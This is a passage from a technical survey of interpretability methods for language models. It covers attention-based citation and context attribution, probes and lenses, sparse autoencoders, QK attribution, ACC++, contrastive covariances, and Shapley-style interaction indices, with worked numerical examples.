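| Best existing method | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

Mihaila describes the CoLA result as a 31% improvement over the best baseline, but choosing tokens at random scored higher on CoLA than all twelve existing methods. ExpNet's improvement over random choice is 21%, and the lower end of ExpNet's confidence interval is 0.389, almost the same as the random result. The existing methods also had to mark a fixed number of tokens in every text, while ExpNet could mark every token that scored above 0.5. On a ranking measure that needs no cut-off, ExpNet came first only on SST-2. Some of its lead therefore probably comes from choosing how many tokens to mark.

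A larger problem is that agreement with human highlights measures plausibility. If annotators mark "operated" but not "she" as a reason for classifying a biography as a surgeon's, a scorer trained on their highlights learns to give low scores to words like "she", even if the classifier relies on them. ExpNet's training also leaves out texts that BERT classified wrongly, although those are often the ones that need explaining. ExpNet may suit an application that needs highlights people would agree with, but its scores aren't evidence of what the model used.

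### Citations from attention during generation

*Reading Citations from Attention* lets the model answer normally and reads the citations from a single attention head, whereas many systems ask the model to write citations along with its answer. To choose the head, the researchers had the model answer 200 questions about long documents and used a separate text-embedding model to match each clause of an answer with the most similar source sentence. A head gained credit when its most-attended token was inside the matching sentence, and lost credit when it concentrated on one sentence even though the clause had no good match.

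For each clause of a new answer, the method adds up the head's attention to each source sentence and rescales the totals into shares that sum to 1. It then scores each sentence by subtracting the shares' normalised entropy, a measure of spread from 0 to 1, from that sentence's share, and cites the sentence only if its score is above −0.7. With four source sentences and equal attention, each scores 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so none is cited. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the top sentence scores about 0.02 and is cited.

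On LongBench-Cite, a set of long-document tasks, reading citations from the best head's attention gave citation F1 scores between 82.7 and 86.4 for four models. Matching by text similarity alone gave at most 68.2. LongCite-8B, a model fine-tuned to write citations, scored 72.0 with the citations it wrote and 86.4 with those read from its attention. Averaging the top ten heads instead of using the best one lowered the score for Qwen2.5-7B from 82.7 to 81.2.

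The paper calls these citations faithful, but it tested only whether the cited text supported each statement, as judged by GPT-4o. It didn't test whether removing the cited sentences changed the output. Errors in the embedding model also affect the choice of head. The model may produce very similar embeddings for "sales rose by 5%" and "sales fell by 5%", so a head could score well for attending to the wrong one.

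Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of test in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*. Their method averages the heads of one layer, just above the middle of the network, and keeps the two prompt tokens that receive the most attention from each answer token. When the model writes "The company earned one million dollars and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013, respectively", it writes "one" before "2012", so its attention at that point may not identify the right year. To correct for this, the method also uses a grammatical parser to find the other words that belong to the same fact, and adds their attention.

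For Qwen2-7B on QuoteSum, a question-answering dataset, this correction raised agreement with human-labelled passages from 79.4% to 93.3%. Removing the chosen passage lowered the log-probability of the words in question by 6.17. The drop was 4.08 without the correction, 0.81 for a random passage and 6.41 for the best possible choice. So averaging heads can work well within a suitable layer, at least when answers mostly repeat the source's wording, as these did.

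However, Llama2-7B's attention located the passages behind Qwen2's answers just as well, with a drop of 6.18. A different model's attention can't reveal how Qwen2 computed its answer. It probably succeeded because only one passage contained the information, so the passage that supported the answer was also the one that caused it.

### New domains and changed models

AT2's coefficients transferred well between datasets, but every dataset involved a single prompt and its response. In a long conversation, the model may rely on its own earlier summary of a source. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline assistant that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. The promise rests on a health reason the customer gave earlier, but single-pass attribution gave the highest score to a cancellation notice that doesn't mention insurance eligibility.

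Across four models, single-pass methods found only 11–38% of the original sources. Tang and colleagues raised this to 82–94% by tracing a statement to earlier turns, then repeating the process on those turns until they reached something the user or system had supplied. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models produced the reference answers and humans checked a sample.

Answers that combine several documents are also difficult. To say when a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo, a model may need one document that names Kinshasa as the capital and another that reports a coup there. Only the second gives the date. Buchmann and Gurevych found that attention-based citation improved on the models' own citations by at least 10% on two new datasets, but partly failed on complex reasoning and on short answers that didn't repeat the source's wording.

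A model may also have the relevant fact in its weights already. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested whether attribution scores could separate passages that supplied new information from passages that repeated what Llama3-8B or Qwen3-8B had learned in training. All the methods tested, including ContextCite, performed close to chance.

Each coefficient belongs to a particular head, so a changed model requires new coefficients. The useful heads were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Old coefficients will still run on a fine-tuned version with the same number of heads, so the user gets no error if the heads' roles have changed. A sensible check is to test whether the old coefficients still predict the results of new ablations, on about a hundred examples, better than a plain average does.

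### Repeated passages

If two passages contain the same fact and either is enough for the answer, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. Random ablations do slightly better because they remove both passages a quarter of the time. If $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is 4 with at least one passage present and 0 with neither, the best linear fit gives each passage a score of 2. This correctly predicts a drop of 4 when both are removed, but it predicts a drop of 2 when only one is removed, where the actual drop is zero.

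More copies make the problem worse. With five copies, only one ablation in 32 removes all of them on average, and there is a 36% chance that none of 32 ablations does. The data for that text would then contain no sign that the fact mattered. AT2 removes individual tokens in training, so the same calculation applies to a crucial number that appears five times.

When AT2 scores a new text, it doesn't measure the effect of removing any of it. If the text repeats a fact and the trusted heads attend mainly to the last copy, that copy gets nearly all the credit, even though the answer would be the same without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights don't account for interactions between tokens. The simplest remedy is to group passages that state the same fact before scoring them, add up their scores, and test the result by removing the whole group.

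## Explaining predictions with hidden states and learned features

AT2 can identify the passage an answer is based on, but its coefficients don't show what the heads copied from the passage or why they attended to it. Finding this out requires looking at the hidden states, which are harder to read than attention weights because each one is a list of hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers.

### Probes

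A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from a hidden state. To check whether a model represents the sentiment of film reviews, someone can record its hidden states for a few thousand labelled reviews, train a classifier on them and test it on new reviews. The model's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe for negative sentiment computes

$$p(\text{negative})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

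where $h$ is the hidden state and training sets $w$ and $b$.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, one for the review's sentiment and one for its length, and later layers use only the first. A probe could recover the length perfectly, even though changing that number would have no effect on the output. A probe that fails is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't recover.

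Probes also need labelled examples for every property, so they find only what someone thought to look for.

### Reading hidden states as words

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labeled data. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the network and converts it into scores for the next token, as if it came from the final layer. Repeating this for every position and layer gives a ranked list of possible next tokens at each one.

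Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, give a formula that covers the logit lens and several successors:

$$\text{lens}(h)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(Lh+b)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for each token, and norm is the model's final rescaling step. The logit lens leaves the hidden state unchanged, so $L$ is the identity matrix and $b$ is zero. This works only if every layer uses the same directions for the same content, so its readings of early layers are often meaningless.

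The tuned lens, from Belrose and colleagues in 2023, learns a separate $L$ and $b$ for each layer, trained to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction. As a result, the readout can show an answer that the model has not yet computed at that layer. For example, if a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a middle layer may have computed only "Texas". A tuned lens could still output "Austin" there, because "Texas" is a good predictor of "Austin" in this context.

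A full lens is also large, with about 16.8 million parameters in $L$ and $b$ for hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Pettyjohn and colleagues reduce this to about 0.5 million by restricting $L$ to a small correction of the identity matrix. This let them fit 482 lenses to a model with 70 billion parameters. With lenses on every component, they found that a behaviour was not necessarily most visible where an intervention changed it most.

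Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published another successor in July 2026. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures how a small change to a hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final hidden states at that position and all later ones. It averages these effects over 1,000 prompts:

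$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

In a simple example, a hidden state is (2, 0), and the later layers on average swap its two numbers. If the output direction for "slow" is (1, 0) and the one for "red" is (0, 1), the logit lens gives "slow" a score of 2 and "red" a score of 0. The Jacobian lens first swaps the numbers to get (0, 2), so it gives "slow" a score of 0 and "red" a score of 2.

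The lens prints the words that the hidden state would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to write now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the readout included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they turn into the next token. The lens also covers only concepts that are a single token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to overcome this restriction.

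The Jacobian lens is built from effects on the output, so it comes closer than a probe to showing what information the model uses. But it averages over many contexts, and the average may not hold for the prediction being explained.

*U-Space* (2026) uses Jacobian-lens directions to read four kinds of uncertainty, including ambiguity and conflicting evidence, while a model reasons. It combines these readings with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities to predict which answers are wrong. Averaged over three models, the combined score had an area under the ROC curve of 71.1%, where 50% is chance, compared with 68.6% for counting the generated tokens. Among answers of similar length, the combined score reached 69.3%, entropy alone 65.8% and token counts 52.4%.

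Predicting errors doesn't establish that the model's reasoning depends on these directions, as the paper acknowledges. It therefore adds a direction $u$ to the hidden state and lets the model continue:

$$h'=h+\lambda\lVert h\rVert u$$

Adding the "ambiguity" direction at selected reasoning tokens, an intervention called steering, made the model less confident in that part of its reasoning. This shows that the direction can affect the output, but not that the amount already present affected a particular answer. Testing that would require removing the amount already present and comparing the effect with that of removing a random direction of the same size.

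### Sparse autoencoders

Lenses describe hidden states in words from the model's vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder learns its own units. It turns a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat h$ and penalises having many active entries. Each entry $f_i$ is a learned feature's activation, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $v_i$ below, is the feature's direction. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), autoencoders typically have 16,384 to 262,144 features, with fewer than 1% active for any input.

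The reconstruction is never exact, so the full equation for a hidden state has an error term:

$$h=\sum_i f_i v_i+b_{\text{dec}}+e$$

Even a small reconstruction error can leave out the information a prediction depends on. Suppose the hidden state is (4, 3, 0.5) and the features reconstruct it as (4, 3, 0). The features account for 99% of the squared length, but they explain none of the prediction if the later layers use only the third number.

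Features can also divide a concept in unhelpful ways. One that appears to mean "negative opinion" might activate on "dull" and "boring" but not on "tedious", which activates another feature instead. Researchers call such arbitrary exceptions feature absorption. Kim and colleagues describe a related failure in which two features split a topic such as mathematics without any clear boundary between them. Each feature looks sensible on its own, so checking them one by one doesn't reveal the problem. Someone who ablates one and sees little change may wrongly conclude that the concept didn't matter.

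No one can read through hundreds of thousands of features, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. Given texts that activate a feature, it generates a possible description of what they have in common. A second language model then scores the description, for example by using it to distinguish activating texts from others. Kim and colleagues point out that neither step can be checked against an independent correct answer. Different models produce contradictory descriptions of the same feature, and different scoring methods give the same description conflicting scores.

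A low score is also hard to interpret. The describing model may have missed a pattern, such as misspellings when a feature activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", and a better description would then raise the score. But if the feature activates on unrelated texts, no description will help. *DECODE* compares descriptions from three models under three scoring methods and includes human judgments of selected features. But agreement between models can come from a shared bias, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who uses a feature in an explanation should therefore first read the texts that activate it, not only its label.

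### Attribution graphs

Unlike a list of active features, an attribution graph shows which of them produced the output. Its nodes are the active features, and each edge measures how much one feature contributed to another in a later layer, or to the output.

Anthropic's first graphs replaced the model's feed-forward parts with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward part's output. They also held the attention weights fixed, which made each feature's effect on the next linear. Error nodes held whatever the features failed to reconstruct. If the largest contributions come from error nodes, the graph leaves that part of the computation unexplained.

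A different problem is that, when attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, completes with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the features for "Sally" in the first sentence to the output "Sally". That edge is correct, but it hardly explains the completion because it leaves out why the model attended to "Sally".

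### Dividing an attention score among pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues' answer, published by Anthropic in July 2025, is QK attribution. It starts from the formula for an attention score. For the hidden states $h_q$ at the query position and $h_k$ at the key position, and leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score is

$$s=(W_Qh_q)^{T}(W_Kh_k)=h_q^{T}\,W_{QK}\,h_k,\qquad W_{QK}=W_Q^{T}W_K$$

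This is bilinear, which means that if one hidden state stays fixed, the score is a linear function of the other. A sparse autoencoder writes both hidden states as sums:

$$h_q=\sum_i a_iv_i+b+e_q,\qquad h_k=\sum_j c_jv_j+b+e_k$$

Here $a_i$ and $c_j$ are the feature activations at the two positions. Putting the sums into the formula and multiplying out gives

$$s=\sum_i\sum_j a_ic_j\,\big(v_i^{T}W_{QK}v_j\big)+\text{terms that contain } b,\ e_q \text{ or } e_k$$

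Each term in the double sum is a query-key match between two learned features. With 50 active features at each position, there are 2,500 such terms, plus 204 that involve a bias or an error. Together they add up exactly to the score, and sorting them by size shows which pairs of features contributed most.

For the second "Aunt" attending to "Sally", the calculation might look like this, with invented numbers:

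| Feature at "Aunt" | Feature at "Sally" | Activations | Match in $W_{QK}$ | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aunt or uncle | Name of an aunt or uncle | 2 × 3 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Aunt or uncle | Any first name | 2 × 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Sadness | Name of an aunt or uncle | 1 × 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Sadness | Any first name | 1 × 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias and error terms | | | | 1.1 |
| Attention score | | | | 7.5 |

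### Head loadings

An explanation of a head's attention is useful only if the head contributed to the output. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate how much of each edge in the graph passed through each head. For a source feature with activation $a_s$ at position $p_s$ and a target feature with activation $a_t$ at position $p_t$, the part of the edge that attention carries is

$$\sum_{h}a_sa_t\,\big(v_t^{T}O_hV_hv_s\big)\,A^{(h)}_{p_t,p_s}$$

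where $V_h$ and $O_h$ are head $h$'s value and output matrices and $A^{(h)}_{p_t,p_s}$ is its attention weight. The term for one head is its head loading. Suppose the activations are 2 and 3. A head with a weight of 0.8 and an output-value match of 0.5 has a loading of 2.4. Another with a weight of 0.9 but a match of 0.02 has a loading of only 0.11, so its attention needs no explanation here.

This works only if the two features are in adjacent layers. Across five layers with 32 heads each, information can pass through one head or stay in place at each layer, which allows about 39 million routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention block. However, contributions through the feed-forward parts are then no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

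### The "Aunt Sally" prompt

To complete the prompt, the model has to record at the first "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". When "Aunt" appears again, it has to find that "Sally" and copy it.

Head loadings show that nearly all the strong edges for the first step pass through the same small group of heads. Their attention scores come mainly from matches between first-name features at "Sally" and title features at "Aunt". The title features also activate on words like "Mr.". The heads copy information from "Aunt" to "Sally", where it activates features that indicate the previous token was "Aunt".

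Another small group of heads carries the edges in the second step. Their scores combine two matches, a general one to any name and a more specific one to the names of aunts and uncles. The more specific match depends on the first step, because the word "Sally" alone doesn't indicate an aunt.

To test this account, the researchers chose the heads with high loadings between "Sally" and the second "Aunt", roughly 3–10% of all heads. They reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where those heads computed their attention scores, leaving the values the heads copied unchanged. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". This supports the explanation well, because the change removed the specific name but the prediction still fit the sentence.

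### Why changing one head may do little

In a model with 1,000 heads, 3–10% would be 30 to 100 heads, which is a lot for copying one name. Kamath and colleagues suspect that later heads compensate. When one head stops attending to "Sally", another in a later layer starts attending to it instead. When they froze the attention weights of all the heads they weren't changing, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They leave a closer study of this compensation to future work.

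Ablating a head can give a misleading measure of its contribution if later heads compensate for its absence. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score for "Sally", and a later head adds 2.5 if the first one is missing. Ablating the first head lowers the score by only 0.5, which is the net effect of removing it. Freezing the later head's attention reveals the full drop of 3, which is what the first head contributed in the original run. A report of a head ablation should therefore specify whether the other heads could change in response.

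The number of heads involved may also reflect how models distribute computation across them. In *Progress on Attention*, an informal note from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained features to reproduce the output of attention layers in an 18-layer transformer. When each feature could use only one head, reaching the same accuracy usually required two to four times as many active features. Explaining one head at a time may therefore miss part of the mechanism, even when heads don't compensate for one another.

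### When the choice of head contains the answer

Attribution graphs with fixed attention can't explain some model behavior. When asked to answer yes or no, Claude 3.5 Haiku writes "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". In both graphs, strong edges ran from features at "banana" to the features for whether the statement was correct, and the differences between the source features didn't explain the different answers.

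But the edges passed through different heads. In the heads that carried the "yellow" edge, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, the match between the features for yellow and banana raised the attention score. In the heads that carried the "red" edge, which they call discordance heads, that match lowered the score and the match between red and banana raised it. When the researchers reduced a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the attention shifted and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

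The model answers multiple-choice questions in a similar way. When it had to choose the year the Second World War ended, the relevant heads tended in general to attend to features for correct answers, and did so more strongly when the context called for a choice. The researchers could only partly trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the contributions from other tokens.

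These case studies of selected prompts show that QK attribution can produce explanations that hold up when tested with an intervention, but not how often it does.

### Limits of QK attribution

QK attribution explains attention scores before the softmax, but the attention weights depend on how those scores compare across positions. If a pair of features added 6 to the score of every position, it would probably be at the top of every list of contributions, yet removing it wouldn't change the weights. Explaining why a head attended to "Sally" also requires explaining why it didn't attend elsewhere. The method calculates the contributions at other positions, including negative ones, but someone has to look through them by hand.

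Word order is another difficulty. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The score becomes

$$s=h_q^{T}\,W_Q^{T}R_{k-q}W_K\,h_k$$

where the rotation $R$ depends on the distance between the tokens. The same two features can then match strongly at one distance and weakly at another, although neither hidden state has changed. Kamath and colleagues expect the method to extend to such models, but they ignored position when they analysed the "Aunt Sally" prompt. If the text mentioned two aunts, position would probably help determine which name the model repeated.

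### Attention-causal communication

Training a sparse autoencoder for every layer is a lot of work if the question concerns a few heads. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, take the directions from the head's own weights instead. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts, each with one direction for the query side and one for the key side:

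$$W_{QK}=\sum_m\sigma_m u_mw_m^{T},\qquad s=\sum_m\sigma_m\,(h_q\cdot u_m)(w_m\cdot h_k)$$

The number of parts is at most the length of the head's key vectors, often 64 or 128, and usually only a few matter for a given pair of tokens. Each hidden state is a sum of what earlier components added, so we can also work out which component wrote along those directions. The method looks for the smallest set of components and directions without which the head wouldn't have attended to that token.

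Franco and Crovella avoid the softmax by using relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first token's relative attention is 1.5. Relative attention is linear, so it is easy to divide among components, but it can be high even when a token gets little attention. With scores of 1, 5 and −10, the first token's relative attention is 3.5, although its softmax weight is only about 0.02.

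The extended version, ACC++, works with the softmax directly. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) consider every combination of one earlier component and one direction. They use integrated gradients to rank these signals by their effect on the attention weight, then remove them in order until the weight falls below a threshold. ACC++ also moves the rotations for word order from the matrix into the hidden states, so each head needs only one decomposition.

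One test of ACC++ uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In Gemma-2 2B, a small model from 2024, the average explanation had 688 components and 7,086 connections with the original method, but 87 components and 215 connections with ACC++. In GPT-2 Small, the average fell from 205 components and 639 connections to 85 and 154. Removing some of the signals often changed how well the models did the task, even though the hidden states stayed almost the same (their cosine similarity to the originals was close to 0.99).

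The explanations also show that a head can use different information to do the same task. In GPT-2 Small, one head copies the correct name whether it comes first or second. When the name comes second, the head responds to a signal that Franco and colleagues' software labels "second item in a parallel pair". When the name comes first, the head relies on more general signals about sentence structure. Identifying the head alone would not reveal this difference.

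However, many signals have no clear description. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of signals had a description that worked better on strongly activating texts than on random ones, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A language model both wrote and judged the descriptions, so they have the same weakness as those of learned features. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused a feed-forward part to produce a signal. It tests each head separately, so it can find that a signal is necessary for one head's attention even when a later head makes up for the signal's loss.

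### Contrastive covariances

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, begin with a feature that a person has chosen. For example, they compare query-key pairs in which the key belongs to the category that the query asks for with pairs in which it doesn't. With $q$ and $k$ now standing for the query and key vectors themselves, they calculate

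$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}[qk^{T}\mid\text{match}]-\mathbb{E}[qk^{T}\mid\text{no match}]$$

Suppose the first number in each vector represents the category and the second something unrelated. A query for fruit is $(1,z)$, a fruit's key is $(1,r)$ and an animal's key is $(-1,r)$. Subtracting the query's outer product with the animal key from its outer product with the fruit key leaves a matrix with 2 in the top left corner, $2z$ in the bottom left and zeros elsewhere. If $z$ averages to zero over many examples, only the 2 remains. Singular value decomposition of the averaged matrix gives the category's direction for queries and for keys.

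In artificial tasks with known features, the method recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the head had room for all of them. Otherwise the head stored features in overlapping directions, and the method could no longer separate them cleanly.

The researchers then studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each took up a single dimension. In 1,000 new prompts, swapping the keys' values in these five dimensions moved attention from the correct item to one from another category, much more than swapping five random dimensions did. Some attention stayed on the correct item, so the heads must also use other information.

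A second task used prompts that listed nine objects in labelled boxes, and the model had to name the box that held one of them. Some heads used the objects' order, which took up two or three dimensions, and the object's identity, which took up nine or ten. Changing either one moved some attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it. Lee and colleagues can also divide each attention score into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder, which shows how much of the score the chosen features fail to explain.

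### Choosing between them

| | QK attribution | ACC++ | Contrastive covariances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explains attention by | Pairs of learned features | Components that write along directions in the head's weights | Features that a person has chosen |
| Needs beforehand | A sparse autoencoder for each layer | A threshold for the attention weight | Matching and non-matching examples |
| Accounts for competition between positions | Only through manual inspection | Yes | Not when dividing scores |
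| Main evidence | Interventions on selected prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Tests on sets of prompts in three small models | Shifts in attention in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B |

Contrastive covariances are useful when a researcher already suspects a particular feature and can write examples with and without it. The method's tests measure changes in attention, so linking the feature to the model's output requires another intervention. ACC++ is more practical for open-ended questions about a model without sparse autoencoders. QK attribution is worth the extra work when the autoencoders exist and the explanation must use recognisable concepts.

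With any method that adds up contributions, it helps to repeat the analysis on a similar prompt that lacks the thing to be explained. A head or feature that makes the same large contribution on both prompts probably isn't specific to the answer. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) makes this comparison with a method that divides attention scores among earlier components. In GPT-2 Small, first-layer components received a lot of credit whether or not the prompt contained the name-completion task. In layers 2 to 6, components that earlier interventions had shown to matter appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often when the task was absent.

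## Measuring interactions by changing the input

A query-key match shows that a head connected two tokens, but each token may still affect the output separately. To test whether two words act jointly, one can compare the model's outputs when the input contains both words, each word alone and neither. This requires no access to the network's weights, so it also works for models available only as an online service.

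### The second difference

For two words, the interaction is the second difference:

$$I=f(\text{both})-f(\text{first})-f(\text{second})+f(\text{neither})$$

Suppose a sentiment model scores texts from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). It gives a text 0 with neither word, −0.2 with only "not", −0.8 with only "bad" and +0.5 with "not bad". If the effects of the two words simply added up, "not bad" would score −1.0. The interaction is the difference, 0.5 − (−1.0) = 1.5.

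Shapley values don't show this interaction separately, because each word's value combines its separate effect with half of the interaction. "Not" lowers the score by 0.2 when added first and raises it by 1.3 when "bad" is already there, which averages 0.55. "Bad" lowers the score by 0.8 when added first and raises it by 0.7 when "not" is already there, which averages −0.05. The two values add up to the correct total of 0.5, but a heatmap would show "not" as a positive word and "bad" as almost irrelevant.

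The sign of an interaction can be misleading. If "dull" and "boring" each score −0.8 alone and −0.9 together, their interaction is +0.7, even though all three texts are negative. The interaction is positive because the second word adds little to the first.

The result also depends on the scale of the output, so a claim that two words interact is incomplete unless it states the scale. Suppose two words each add 2 to the log-odds of a positive label, starting from even odds. The interaction in log-odds is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.98, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.50, which give an interaction of −0.28.

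### More than two words

In a longer text, the second difference also depends on which other words are present. If $T$ is the set of other words that remain, the interaction between words $i$ and $j$ is

$$\delta_{ij}f(T)=f(T\cup\{i,j\})-f(T\cup\{i\})-f(T\cup\{j\})+f(T)$$

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) discusses functions that return 1 when a majority of their inputs are present. With three inputs, any two are enough. If the third is absent, the interaction between the first two is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If the third is present, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A single interaction score for this pair therefore depends on how a method weights the two cases.

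The Möbius transform avoids averaging over contexts by giving every group of words its own coefficient. For a group $S$, the coefficient is

$$a(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}f(T)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of words in the group. In the first example, the coefficients are 0 for the empty text, −0.2 for "not", −0.8 for "bad" and 1.5 for the pair. Adding up the coefficients of all groups contained in a text gives the model's exact output for it.

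The transform makes no assumptions about the model, but it produces $2^n$ coefficients for $n$ words. It also amplifies noise. The coefficient for a group of ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so independent errors of about 0.01 in each output would produce an error of about 0.32 in the coefficient.

### Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap

A shorter explanation lists only groups of up to $k$ words and has to divide any larger interactions among them. The Shapley-Taylor index does this with the formula

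$$I_S=\begin{cases}\delta_Sf(\varnothing)&\text{if }|S|<k\\[6pt]\dfrac{k}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{\delta_Sf(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}&\text{if }|S|=k\end{cases}$$

where $N$ contains all the words and $\delta_S$ extends the second difference to groups of any size. With $k=2$, a word's score is simply its effect on an empty text. A pair's score averages its second differences over contexts. In the majority example, each pair gets ⅔ × (1 − ½) = ⅓, so the three pairs share the output of 1.

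Faith-Shap, from Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *FAITH-SHAP*, chooses all the scores together. It looks for scores $E_T$ whose sums come as close as possible to the model's output for every subset of the words:

$$\min_E\sum_{S\subseteq N}\mu(S)\Big(f(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\,|T|\le k}E_T\Big)^2,\qquad \mu(S)\propto\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The sums must match the output exactly for the empty and the complete text. A variant called Faith-Banzhaf weights all subsets equally and drops this requirement.

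A function from Dhamdhere and colleagues shows how the methods differ. Each of three words adds 1 to the output, and there is an extra $c$ when all three are present. With $c=6$, the complete text scores 9, and the methods give these scores:

| Method | Each word | Each pair | All three | Sum of all scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Möbius transform | 1 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 1 | 2 | – | 9 |
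| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | 0 | 3 | – | 9 |
| Shapley interaction index, up to pairs | 3 | 3 | – | 18 |

None of the methods limited to pairs can show how this function works, because it has no interaction between only two words. For a text with two of the words, the true output is 2, but the Shapley-Taylor scores add up to 4 and the Faith-Shap scores to 3. Faith-Shap's smaller error here comes with an error on single words, for which it predicts 0 instead of 1.

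### Why there are several extensions of the Shapley value

For single inputs, four properties determine the Shapley value completely:

- Linearity: the scores for the sum of two functions are the sums of their scores.
- Symmetry: inputs with identical effects get identical scores.
- Dummy: an input that never changes the output gets zero.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the complete and the empty input.

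These properties no longer determine the scores once pairs get scores too. In the three-word example, the scores for words and pairs must add up to 9, but the properties don't determine how much of that goes to the pairs, so each method needs an additional rule.

The Shapley interaction index, the oldest of the three, defines a pair's score as the change in one word's Shapley value when the other goes from always absent to always present. It satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy property but not efficiency, which is why its scores in the table add up to 18. In the majority example, it gives each pair zero because the interactions of 1 and −1 cancel. The Shapley-Taylor index satisfies all four properties and adds a rule that large interactions go only to the largest groups in the explanation. Faith-Shap also satisfies all four and requires the scores to minimise a weighted squared error.

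Tsai and colleagues object that the Shapley-Taylor rule can hide strong interactions. In their example, eleven people each contribute 1 unit to a task that requires at least two people, and each pair loses 0.2 units through poor cooperation. Five people achieve 5 − 2 = 3 units, but all eleven achieve 11 − 11 = 0. Shapley-Taylor gives every person and every pair a score of zero. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used in the example.

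This is a good argument for Faith-Shap when the scores have to predict the effect of removing several inputs. Shapley-Taylor is easier to defend when a word's score should measure the effect of that word alone, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one purpose over the other.

### Archipelago and integrated Hessians

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, separate the question of which words interact from the question of what the group does. Their method, Archipelago, scores a group $S$ as an "island", with every other word replaced by a baseline:

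$$\phi(S)=f(S)-f(\varnothing)$$

"Not bad" gets 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. For "dull" and "boring", the island score is −0.9, while the interaction is +0.7. Tsang and colleagues argue that readers expect to see −0.9 for two negative words. The island score measures what the phrase contributes on its own, but it combines the words' separate and joint effects, so a group of words that don't interact at all can have a high score.

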